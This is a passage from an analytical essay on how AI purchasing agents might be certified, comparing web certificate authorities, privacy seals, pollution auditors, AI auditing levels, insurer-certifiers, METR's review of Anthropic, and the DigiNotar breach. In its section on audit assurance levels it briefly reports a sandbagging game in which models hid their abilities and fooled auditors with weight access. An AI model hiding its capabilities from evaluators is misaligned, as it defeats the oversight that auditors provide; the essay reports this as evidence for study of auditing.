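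Suppose an attacker controls the wireless network in a café and shows a customer a false certificate for her bank. Notaries elsewhere connect to the bank by other routes, receive the real certificate and report the difference. If the customer later stops trusting one notary, she can drop it without losing access to any site, because the others can vouch for the same sites.

Marlinspike demonstrated Convergence with a Firefox add-on, and the security company Qualys announced that it would run two notaries. But Marlinspike released the last version in January 2012. A year later he was working on a less ambitious proposal, and wrote that it was impossible to build a Convergence extension for Chrome.

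Convergence had other practical problems. Somebody had to keep the notaries running, even though users paid nothing. Most people also never change their default settings, so a browser maker that adopted Convergence would have chosen the notaries for most users and kept most of the power that Marlinspike wanted to take away.

Letting users choose which certifiers to trust may suit agents better, because many of the users relying on certification are companies with staff who can maintain a list. Chrome already lets a business install its own trust anchors and override Google's removals. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes a similar option for agents, in which a website can load lists of agents' keys from several registries at once and check each list independently.

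Having several certifiers vote on an agent's behaviour would take much more work than having several notaries vote on a certificate. A notary could check a certificate with one quick connection, but three laboratories would each need access to the purchasing agent and thousands of test runs to judge whether it leaks card details. The laboratories might also miss the same weakness if they all used the same attack scenarios.

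### Who could play the browser's part for agents

The best-known agent programs of 2025 and 2026 approve agents directly, rather than approving certifiers as a root program does. Still, the operators of these agent programs are plausible candidates for the browser's role, along with model providers, large buyers and governments.

| Candidate | Does it act for the relying party? | Can it remove a certifier without consent? | Would it publish its reasons? |
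|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that admits or blocks agents | Largely, since websites are its customers | Yes | So far, mainly to the applicant |
| Payment network | Partly, since it also serves shoppers and banks | Yes, for its own payments | Only if it adopted a public process |
| Model provider | Poorly, since agent makers are its customers | Only for agents on models it hosts | It has little reason to |
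| Large buyer | Yes, it is the relying party | Yes, for its own purchases | It has little reason to |
| Government | Partly, since it has other aims too | Yes, within the law | Often, if the law requires it |

Among platforms, Cloudflare comes closest to a browser maker's position. Its network stands between visitors and roughly a fifth of all websites, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). In 2025 it introduced a "signed agents" category for agents that act for many users and sign their requests. It merged that category into its older "Verified" category in July 2026.

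Cloudflare's *Verified bots* lists two conditions for verified status. An agent must identify itself honestly, for example with a cryptographic signature, and it must behave acceptably, which includes following a website's instructions to automated visitors and keeping its request rate reasonable. Cloudflare can observe this behavior itself because the requests pass through its network, but it could not tell from those requests whether the purchasing agent later sent a card number elsewhere.

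If an agent breaks the rules, Cloudflare removes it from the list. After repeated violations, it can also withdraw the status from everything an organisation operates. This prevents a company from keeping one well-behaved agent for show while another misbehaves. Some applicants complained that Cloudflare's review was a "black box" because it told them very little. Since August 2026, rejected applicants have been able to see the reasons in their own accounts, whereas anyone can follow Mozilla's discussions.

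Cloudflare sets the defaults, but website owners can change them. From 15 September 2026, websites that newly join its network block agents on pages with advertising by default. Agent Community, a critic, calls the scheme a "moat" because agents would depend on a single network's registry for their reputation. Cloudflare also has a conflict similar to Google's, because it runs automated services of its own, one of which appears next to ChatGPT in its sample registry.

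Even a well-run list may not give the supplier enough information, because many agents run on a shared service that anyone can hire. Cloudflare warns that a website may trust the operator of such a service without trusting every customer who uses it. A supplier that accepts the service would still need to know whether company X sent the order.

**Payment networks.** Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa gives each approved agent a signing key, and shops check the agent's signature against Visa's registry. The signed message can show that the agent intends to browse or buy, and whether its user already has an account with the shop. Mastercard's Agent Pay also requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay, according to FF News.

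A payment network has two advantages over a browser maker. It can refuse payments, and it learns about disputed charges. If many stolen card numbers had passed through the same agent, the network might notice the pattern long before any single cardholder did. But it earns money when agents buy things, and its customers have conflicting interests when an order is disputed, because the shopper wants a refund and the shop wants to keep the money.

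Approval by Visa or Mastercard also does not establish whether the agent bought what its user wanted. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) introduced another Mastercard scheme, Verifiable Intent, by asking how to know that an agent does exactly what its user asked "and nothing more". Company X would need an answer before relying on a payment network to judge its purchasing agent.

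**Model providers.** A company that hosts a model can cut off an agent that misuses it, but it can't cut off agents that run on downloaded copies. Strict rules could cost the company sales, because its customers are the agent makers. It would also have to judge evidence about its own product. Providers are better placed to vouch for facts they know first-hand. For example, OpenAI already signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, and several web platforms check the signatures.

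A large buyer, such as a supermarket chain, could require its suppliers' agents to carry certificates from certifiers on its own list. It would have a strong reason to choose well, since it would bear the loss from a bad choice. A small supplier could copy the list, but the chain would have picked certifiers for its own risks, such as dishonest invoices, and might care very little about protecting anyone else's card details.

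A government can be a large buyer too. PYMNTS reports that the office of the US intelligence official Doug Cossa planned to pilot identity management tools in the autumn of 2026 that would use an agent's identity to determine what it may do. Governments can also compel certifiers to open their records, which no company can. But under a rule for agents similar to Article 45a, the supplier might have to resume accepting a certifier it considered unsafe, if an official disagreed.

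### One list, a federation or separate anchors

On a single shared list, any accepted certifier can vouch for any agent. This is convenient, because company X needs only one certificate to deal with every supplier. It also means that everyone depends on the least reliable certifier on the list. Suppose there are 100 certifiers, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a failure that lets an attacker obtain false certificates. The chance that at least one of them fails in a year is

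1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Web browsers accept a certificate authority's signature for any domain unless the authority has technical limits on its scope. This is a weakness because an authority can sign for a bank's domain without ever having dealt with the bank.

In a federation, each organisation runs its own certifier and decides which others to accept. Company X and the supplier each vouch for their own agents. In the simulated federation of eight organisations, a CA could vouch only for agents of its own organisation, so a stolen key could not produce valid certificates for the other seven. The main difficulty is the number of agreements. If every pair of organisations needs one, n organisations need n(n − 1)/2, which is 28 for eight organisations and 499,500 for a thousand. The supplier and company X also start as strangers, so they would have no agreement when the first order arrived.

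A common set of rules can replace these separate agreements. Under the revised eIDAS regulation, when a public body in one EU country certifies a fact from its official records, every other member state must recognise the certificate as coming from such a body. The drawback is that each country depends partly on the others' supervision.

Federation works well for facts that an organisation controls. Company X is a good authority on whether an agent belongs to it and how much that agent may spend. But it has an interest in saying that its agent negotiates honestly, so the supplier would want someone else to vouch for that.

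The supplier could instead use separate trust anchors for separate kinds of claim. It might trust a CA on who owns the agent, a chip maker on which software is running, a payment service on the $500 limit, and a testing laboratory on how often the agent leaks card details. Browser makers are already moving in this direction. Mozilla trusts newly added root certificates for either websites or email, but not both. Google accepts new ones only for websites and is phasing out older roots that also serve other purposes.

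### Limiting the damage from a failed certifier

A certifier's scope limits the damage from a stolen key only if the relying party's software enforces it. On the web, a certificate authority (CA) can set that scope with a *name constraint*, a list of permitted domains inside an intermediate certificate. For example, a CA could limit a university's intermediate certificate to names under university.example. If a thief stole the university's key and signed a certificate for a bank, browsers would reject it, but the thief could still impersonate any site at the university. Mozilla encourages CAs to restrict all their intermediate certificates in some way, but concedes that this isn't always practical.

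The same approach could work for agents. Suppose a thief steals the testing laboratory's key and wants to place an order in company X's name. If the supplier accepts the laboratory for every claim, the thief can forge the agent's ownership, spending limit and test record. If the supplier accepts the laboratory only for test results, the thief would also need to deceive or compromise the certifiers responsible for ownership and spending limits.

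Narrower scopes reduce both the chance and the extent of trouble. If only two of the 100 certifiers in the example were allowed to vouch for the behaviour of purchasing agents, the chance that at least one of those two would fail in a year would be 1 − 0.99^2, or about 2%. Company X would no longer have to worry about forged test results from the other 98.

A certifier can also limit how much depends on each of its keys. Google points out that replacing a single intermediate certificate on the web can require withdrawing tens or hundreds of millions of others, and it is exploring shorter-lived intermediates. A laboratory could similarly use a new signing key each month, so that if a key were stolen, only that month's certificates would be in doubt.

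These limits have drawbacks. If the supplier requires four signatures, an honest agent can lose a sale because one certifier is offline or has let a certificate expire. Dividing the work also doesn't make the laboratory more careful. If its tests routinely miss a common trick for extracting card numbers, every certificate it has signed for a purchasing agent may be wrong, even though it never exceeded its scope and nobody stole its key.

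## Who might certify agents, and who pays them

Somebody has to pay a laboratory to test how often company X's agent leaks card details before the supplier can rely on the result. The agent's maker is most likely to pay, because it needs the certificate to sell its product. Websites pay commercial CAs in much the same way. But if a CA signs for the wrong person, the real owner of the domain can object, and browser makers can remove the CA from their trusted lists. A laboratory that passes a leaky agent keeps its fee and its customer, and may never hear about the leaks.

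Economists have measured how well this arrangement worked for a website privacy seal and for factory pollution audits.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the late 1990s a website could apply to TRUSTe, an American certifier, for a privacy seal to display on its registration and checkout pages. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

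Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. Let P(t) be the share of all sites that are trustworthy, and let s mean that a site has the seal. By Bayes' rule, the share of sealed sites that are trustworthy is

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)].

A seal should increase a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites get the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. A certifier can reject bad applicants and still fail this test if untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose 10% of untrustworthy sites apply for a seal, but only 5% of trustworthy ones do. If the certifier accepts all the trustworthy applicants and rejects a fifth of the untrustworthy ones, it certifies 5% of trustworthy sites and 8%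 of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who sees the seal should trust the site a little less.

Edelman judged which sites were untrustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in every form it found on a site and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

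| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference was smaller but remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Among all members, including less popular sites, the untrustworthy share rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. For that calculation, Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

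When an earlier version appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, pointing out that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both facts may be true, but they don't rebut Edelman's findings, because they concern how applicants fared and he compared certified sites with all others. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe tested different things. TRUSTe set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so a site could send its users huge amounts of advertising and still obey the rules. Some of the gap therefore comes from the same misunderstanding as with the padlock, since visitors took a seal about privacy policies as a sign of good conduct in general.

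TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. Edelman found reports of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Edelman partly blames the fees, because TRUSTe was paid only for the sites it certified.

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, yet its members did no worse than other sites. It required sites to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. This is weak evidence that a certifier can charge the companies it certifies and still issue reliable certificates. With only three bad sites, the difference could be due to chance, and among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the seal was negative, though not statistically significant. The stricter checks also produced a backlog, and BBBOnLine eventually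 closed the programme to new applicants after issuing a few hundred seals.

Edelman suggests that people are slow to learn to ignore a bad seal, which delays the point when websites should, in theory, stop paying for it. TRUSTe's early members were reputable, and later members could profit for years from the impression the early ones had made. The same could happen with a certifier of agents if it started with a few well-known companies and relaxed its standards as it grew.

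The FTC had once endorsed certification schemes like TRUSTe's. In November 2014, however, it charged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

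Edelman could only observe the existing market for seals. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how auditors got work and were paid, and measured the effect.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the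 most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
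- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully when the pool paid them, so the new system probably did not just attract more honest firms.

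In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories with the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest factories had cut the most. Duflo and colleagues presume that managers expected accurate reports to reach the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment introduced all four changes at once, so it can't separate their effects, although other evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could top up an auditor's flat fee with a bribe, and an auditor who had to find his own customers would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

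The same design could work for agents. Makers would pay into a pool, a laboratory chosen at random would test each agent, and another laboratory would repeat one in five sets of tests on the same version of the agent. A laboratory that invented results for ten agents would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every repeat. Two honest laboratories will sometimes get slightly different leak rates. But if one reports no leaks in 5,000 runs and the other finds 30 in 1,000 runs drawn from the same scenarios, chance is not a plausible explanation. Repeating the tests would not reveal a trick that both laboratories' scenarios missed.

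A bigger obstacle is that somebody has to require agent makers to take part. A factory in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure, but no agent maker faces a similar penalty. A platform or payment network could make joining the pool a condition of admission, much as root programs already require certificate authorities to undergo audits.

### What each candidate has to lose

No candidate is strong on every point, and the best-informed ones tend to have the most to gain from a favourable result.

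| Candidate | Competence | Access | Income | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the agent best | Nearly complete, except to a rented model | Sales of the agent | Customers and lawsuits, if someone traces the harm |
| Commercial CA | Keys, domains and company records | What the applicant provides | Fees from applicants | Browsers' trust in its web certificates, but so far little over agents |
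| Audit firm | Records and procedures, with varying skill in AI | What the contract allows | Fees from the audited company | Reputation, and sometimes damages |
| Insurer | Pricing losses that are frequent enough to count | What it demands before selling a policy | Premiums | Claims under its policies |
| Non-profit evaluator | Often strong at testing models | What the developer volunteers | Mostly donations and grants | Reputation |
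| Public body | Depends on whether it can hire experts | What the law lets it demand | Taxes or fees | Public criticism, but rarely money |

The best argument for letting developers certify their own agents is that they know things nobody else can easily find out. A developer can run 5,000 simulated purchases after every update, and complaints from all its customers reach it first. It could also promise to compensate anyone whose card details the agent leaks. That promise would be useful to company X even if X distrusted the developer's tests. But the developer decides which results to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many bad runs it left out.

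Commercial certificate authorities have decades of practice in protecting signing keys, withdrawing certificates and reporting their own mistakes. They could handle the part of certifying agents that resembles their current work, such as confirming that a test report comes from a particular laboratory and concerns company X's agent. Their experience with "Stripe, Inc" gives little reason to trust them to judge how an agent behaves.

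Audit firms are used to seeing secrets and publishing conclusions about them. But their usual contract is the one that failed in Gujarat, and reformers have found it hard to change. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, put the auditors of American public companies under a new supervisor that could investigate and fine them. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Before their own experiment, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

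### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a profession of AI auditors with better incentives. The auditors would use non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that develop the most capable models. They would examine each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, because much of the risk comes from the company's decisions and security.

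Since audits differ in depth, each report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI in general, but they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

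The auditor assumes even less at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible. The sandbagging game illustrates the difficulty of AAL-4. Auditors with full access to a model's weights confidently recommended one of the two models that had been hiding their abilities.

Auditors' access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It could include the model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of the company's decisions and interviews with its staff. To protect secrets, the company might show some documents on its own premises to only a few auditors, who would sign strict confidentiality agreements.

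Several of the proposed safeguards address who pays. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't choose one in their main recommendations.

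They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the supervisor that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give it roughly the power over auditors that a root program has over CAs. In Gujarat, however, the regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, and reports became more truthful only after somebody changed how auditors were paid and began repeating their measurements. A supervisor for AI auditors would probably need to do some testing itself.

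An audit of the company behind model M would not cover company X's purchasing agent, which has its own instructions and tools. But the idea of stating a level of assurance would also work well for agents, because the supplier could see whether the laboratory had relied on the maker's own records or had obtained the agent independently.

### An insurer that also certifies

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, runs a certification scheme for them called AIUC-1. Its standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An approved auditor checks the applicant's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by leaking data. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months. Schellman was the first audit firm AIUC approved, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents,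 was among the first companies certified.

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs tests and sells the insurance, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Each additional certificate could lead to an insurance sale, and an auditor that fails too many applicants needs approval from a company that would like more customers. On the web, by contrast, a certificate authority sells certificates, but browser makers decide whether it can keep selling them.

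Defenders of the arrangement reply that AIUC has a reason to certify carefully, because if it certifies and insures a careless agent, it bears the claims. TRUSTe did not face that risk, since it told visitors in its terms not to rely on the seal at all. An insurer also has a reason to record what goes wrong, which would help it choose better tests.

This reply is sound for losses that somebody notices, can trace to the agent and can claim under the policy. Card leaks often cannot be traced to the agent. The laboratory's tests could not rule out about seven leaks a year at company X. Suppose that many occur and each costs its victims $500, for a total of $3,500 a year. If only one in ten can be traced to the agent, the insurer would expect to pay $350 a year. An extra test that prevented every leak for $1,000 a year would be well worth the price to the victims, but not to the insurer.

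A young company collects premiums immediately, but claims may take years, so it could grow quickly on weak standards before facing the losses. If another insurer backs the policies it arranges, that insurer may bear most of the losses. Because many agents run on the same few models, one newly discovered trick could produce claims from a large share of the certified agents in the same week.

Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who urge governments to settle these requests quickly. They also recommend that governments buy only from leading AI developers with explicit insurance for AI risks. That would create business for companies like AIUC. Two AIUC staff are among the paper's many authors, though listed authors do not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

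A relying party could get most of the benefit of AIUC's model if another organisation set the standard and chose the auditors. The insurer would still have to pay for bad certificates but could no longer relax the rules to sell more policies.

### METR at Anthropic

Non-profit evaluators seem to avoid the problem of fees altogether. The best-known is METR, which tests the most capable models and does not need to sell certificates. Its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, indicates how independent this makes it.

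METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training measurements, the computing power used in each area, forecasts, and test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

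METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

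The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold meant to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, while Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

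In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic, finding that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees might have found either criticism harder to publish.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason because speeding up AI research could do harm. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic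 co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and the public ended up having to trust METR's account of Anthropic instead of Anthropic's own.

The agreement limited the damage by allowing METR to reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing evidence. A certifier of agents could insist on the same term, so that a maker could keep its customers' data private without concealing that evidence was missing.

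METR took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, but it depended on the company in other ways. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. During this period, Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR itself noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Access may give Anthropic more influence over METR than money would, because METR can look for other donors but only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's data.

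In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. He argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and social ties to the company that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies, which supports part of his argument. But METR also published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it merely provides cover. It was an effective critic, although it had no power to compel Anthropic to act.

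In October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's criteria for evaluators, who should hold no equity in Anthropic. The criteria are sensible, but the company being evaluated decides who meets them, which is the choice the factory lost in Gujarat.

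Even with better access, evaluators would still need specific claims to test. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies rarely make safety claims structured enough for anyone to verify. METR had a number to test because Anthropic had stated that the speed-up was below two. A promise that an agent "handles data responsibly" would give an evaluator no comparable figure to test, however many documents the evaluator could read.

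### Public bodies and the EU's notified bodies

A public body can have a legal right to see evidence and an income that the developer can't affect, both of which METR lacked. Its inspectors earn the same salary whatever they find. But it may be slow, struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want, and answer to a government with its own reasons to favour a domestic company.

The European Union uses both public and private certifiers. An organisation called a notified body must assess some regulated products, such as many medical devices, before they can go on sale. Most notified bodies are private companies. A national authority examines and appoints them, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this system to some high-risk uses of AI.

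Under the Act, a notified body may not design, sell or use the kind of system it assesses, or advise companies on it. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. The national authority monitors the body's work and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its appointment, and the Commission can investigate doubts about its competence. A scheme like AIUC's, in which one company writes the rules and sells a product to those who pass, would be hard to fit within these limits.

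Yet the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. The Act also lets providers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, with biometric systems the main exception. An agent that orders office supplies almost certainly wouldn't count as high-risk, so company X's supplier shouldn't expect an EU body to have examined it.

The medical version of this system failed badly with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it always announced its visits, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of many medical devices at least once every five years. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would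 be for the laboratory to place a trap offer from an invented supplier among ordinary offers without telling the agent's maker.

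## False certificates and compromised certifiers

TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited the implant factory, but their approval was still wrong. A certificate can also be wrong because no inspector visited or because a forger signed it. On the web, almost all such failures are called misissuance, which means signing a certificate that the certifier's rules or the facts did not permit.

Suppose a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate for shop.example. If a stranger holds the key, the certificate is false. If the shop holds the key but the CA never checked who controlled the domain, the certificate is accurate but issuing it broke the rules, and the CA has to report the error even though it hurt nobody.

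For agents, it helps to separate three faults:

- *Skipped checks.* The certifier did not do the work it attests to. For example, the laboratory signs a statement about 5,000 simulated purchases but ran only 500.
- *A wrong conclusion.* The laboratory ran all 5,000 purchases honestly, but the agent leaks card details far more often than the certificate suggests.
- *A forged signature.* Somebody else used the laboratory's key to sign a test record for an agent that the laboratory had never seen.

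Skipped checks and forged signatures have clear equivalents on the web. Wrong conclusions are rare there, because the token directly tests control of a domain. Mistaken identity checks are a closer parallel to a laboratory's wrong conclusion about an agent, since Fox Tempest very likely used stolen identities to pass Microsoft's checks. But Microsoft could later establish that the applicants were not who they claimed to be, while a laboratory that wrongly concludes that an agent is safe may never discover the error.

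### An agent that passes its tests and then leaks

Suppose the laboratory tests the purchasing agent as agreed and the agent passes, but a month later the agent gives company X's card number to a stranger. Was the certificate misissued?

If the certificate states that the agent "does not disclose card details", the leak proves it false, so the facts did not permit it. But the laboratory followed every rule, and any other laboratory running the same tests would also have signed. If this counted as misissuance, a laboratory's record would depend largely on luck, because the same certificate would count as sound if the agent had happened never to meet that stranger.

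The narrower certificate is easier to judge. It puts the leak rate on ordinary orders below 0.3%. At company X's 200 orders a month, an agent with a rate of exactly 0.3% would leak at least once in a month with probability

1 − 0.997^200 ≈ 45%.

One leak is therefore consistent with the certificate. Two or more leaks would happen in about 12% of months, and three or more in about 2%. After three leaks, company X could reasonably conclude that the true rate is above the limit, or that its orders no longer resemble the ones the laboratory replayed.

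Even a leak rate above the limit would not show that the laboratory did anything wrong. An agent that leaks slightly more often than 0.3% of the time still has almost a 5% chance of showing no leaks in testing, and the laboratory discloses that risk by stating its confidence level on the certificate. It seems best to call the certificate misissued only if the laboratory misdescribed its own work, for instance by leaving out failed runs or using easier scenarios than the annex lists. Otherwise the laboratory issued it properly, and should withdraw it once the evidence contradicts it.

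Under this definition, a laboratory could choose easy scenarios, describe them accurately and never misissue a certificate, although its certificates would be nearly worthless. The supplier would have to judge such a laboratory on its whole record. If makers submit 400 agents, honest tests at 95% confidence should on average pass fewer than 20 that exceed the limit, even if all 400 exceed it. If 60 certified agents turn out to exceed it, the tests probably did not resemble ordinary use. However, somebody would have to trace the leaks to discover this, and many leave no evidence.

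Wrong conclusions of this kind do occur on the web, but they concern the certificate authorities (CAs) themselves. Auditors examine how a CA protects its keys, and browser makers use the audit reports to judge whether it will keep protecting them. In an audit report on the Dutch CA DigiNotar for PricewaterhouseCoopers, de Bruijn (2008) warned that later changes to DigiNotar's systems, or to its compliance with its own rules, could make the findings invalid for future periods.

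### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a service for notaries and later issued certificates for Dutch government websites. In 2011 an intruder took control of its signing systems. The security company Fox-IT reconstructed the events, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
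| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder signs the first false certificates, including one for Google's domains |
| 19 July | A routine check finds 128 false certificates, and DigiNotar revokes them |
| 20–27 July | DigiNotar finds and revokes another 204 |
| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google users in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran reports a browser warning on a Google forum |
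| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar and takes over its operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The investigators identified 531 false certificates, for names that included Facebook, Skype and the CIA. There may have been more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Prins (2011) noted in Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that DigiNotar's records did not even contain the serial number of the Google certificate.

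With that certificate, an attacker could pose as Google and read what users sent. Browsers that received it checked with DigiNotar whether it was still valid, so investigators could use these requests to estimate the number of victims. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95% of the requests came from Iran. The attacker could probably read people's email and use it to reset their passwords on other services. Chrome detected the forgery because it applied an extra check to Google's own sites. Most other browsers accepted the certificate because its DigiNotar signature was genuine.

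DigiNotar knew about the intrusion 16 days before the mass interception began, but told neither the public nor the government. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a report by the Dutch government's audit service, notes that CAs in the government's scheme had a contractual duty to report serious incidents. If DigiNotar had done so in July, browser makers could have removed it from their lists of trusted CAs before most of the victims encountered the false certificate. Even after the news broke, DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, expected the effect on its certificate business to be "minimal", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

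The forgeries also meant that nobody could rely on even the genuine certificates from DigiNotar's affected systems. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder could have produced certificates with the same serial number, dates and other details as genuine ones, differing only in the key, and nobody could rule out that this had happened.

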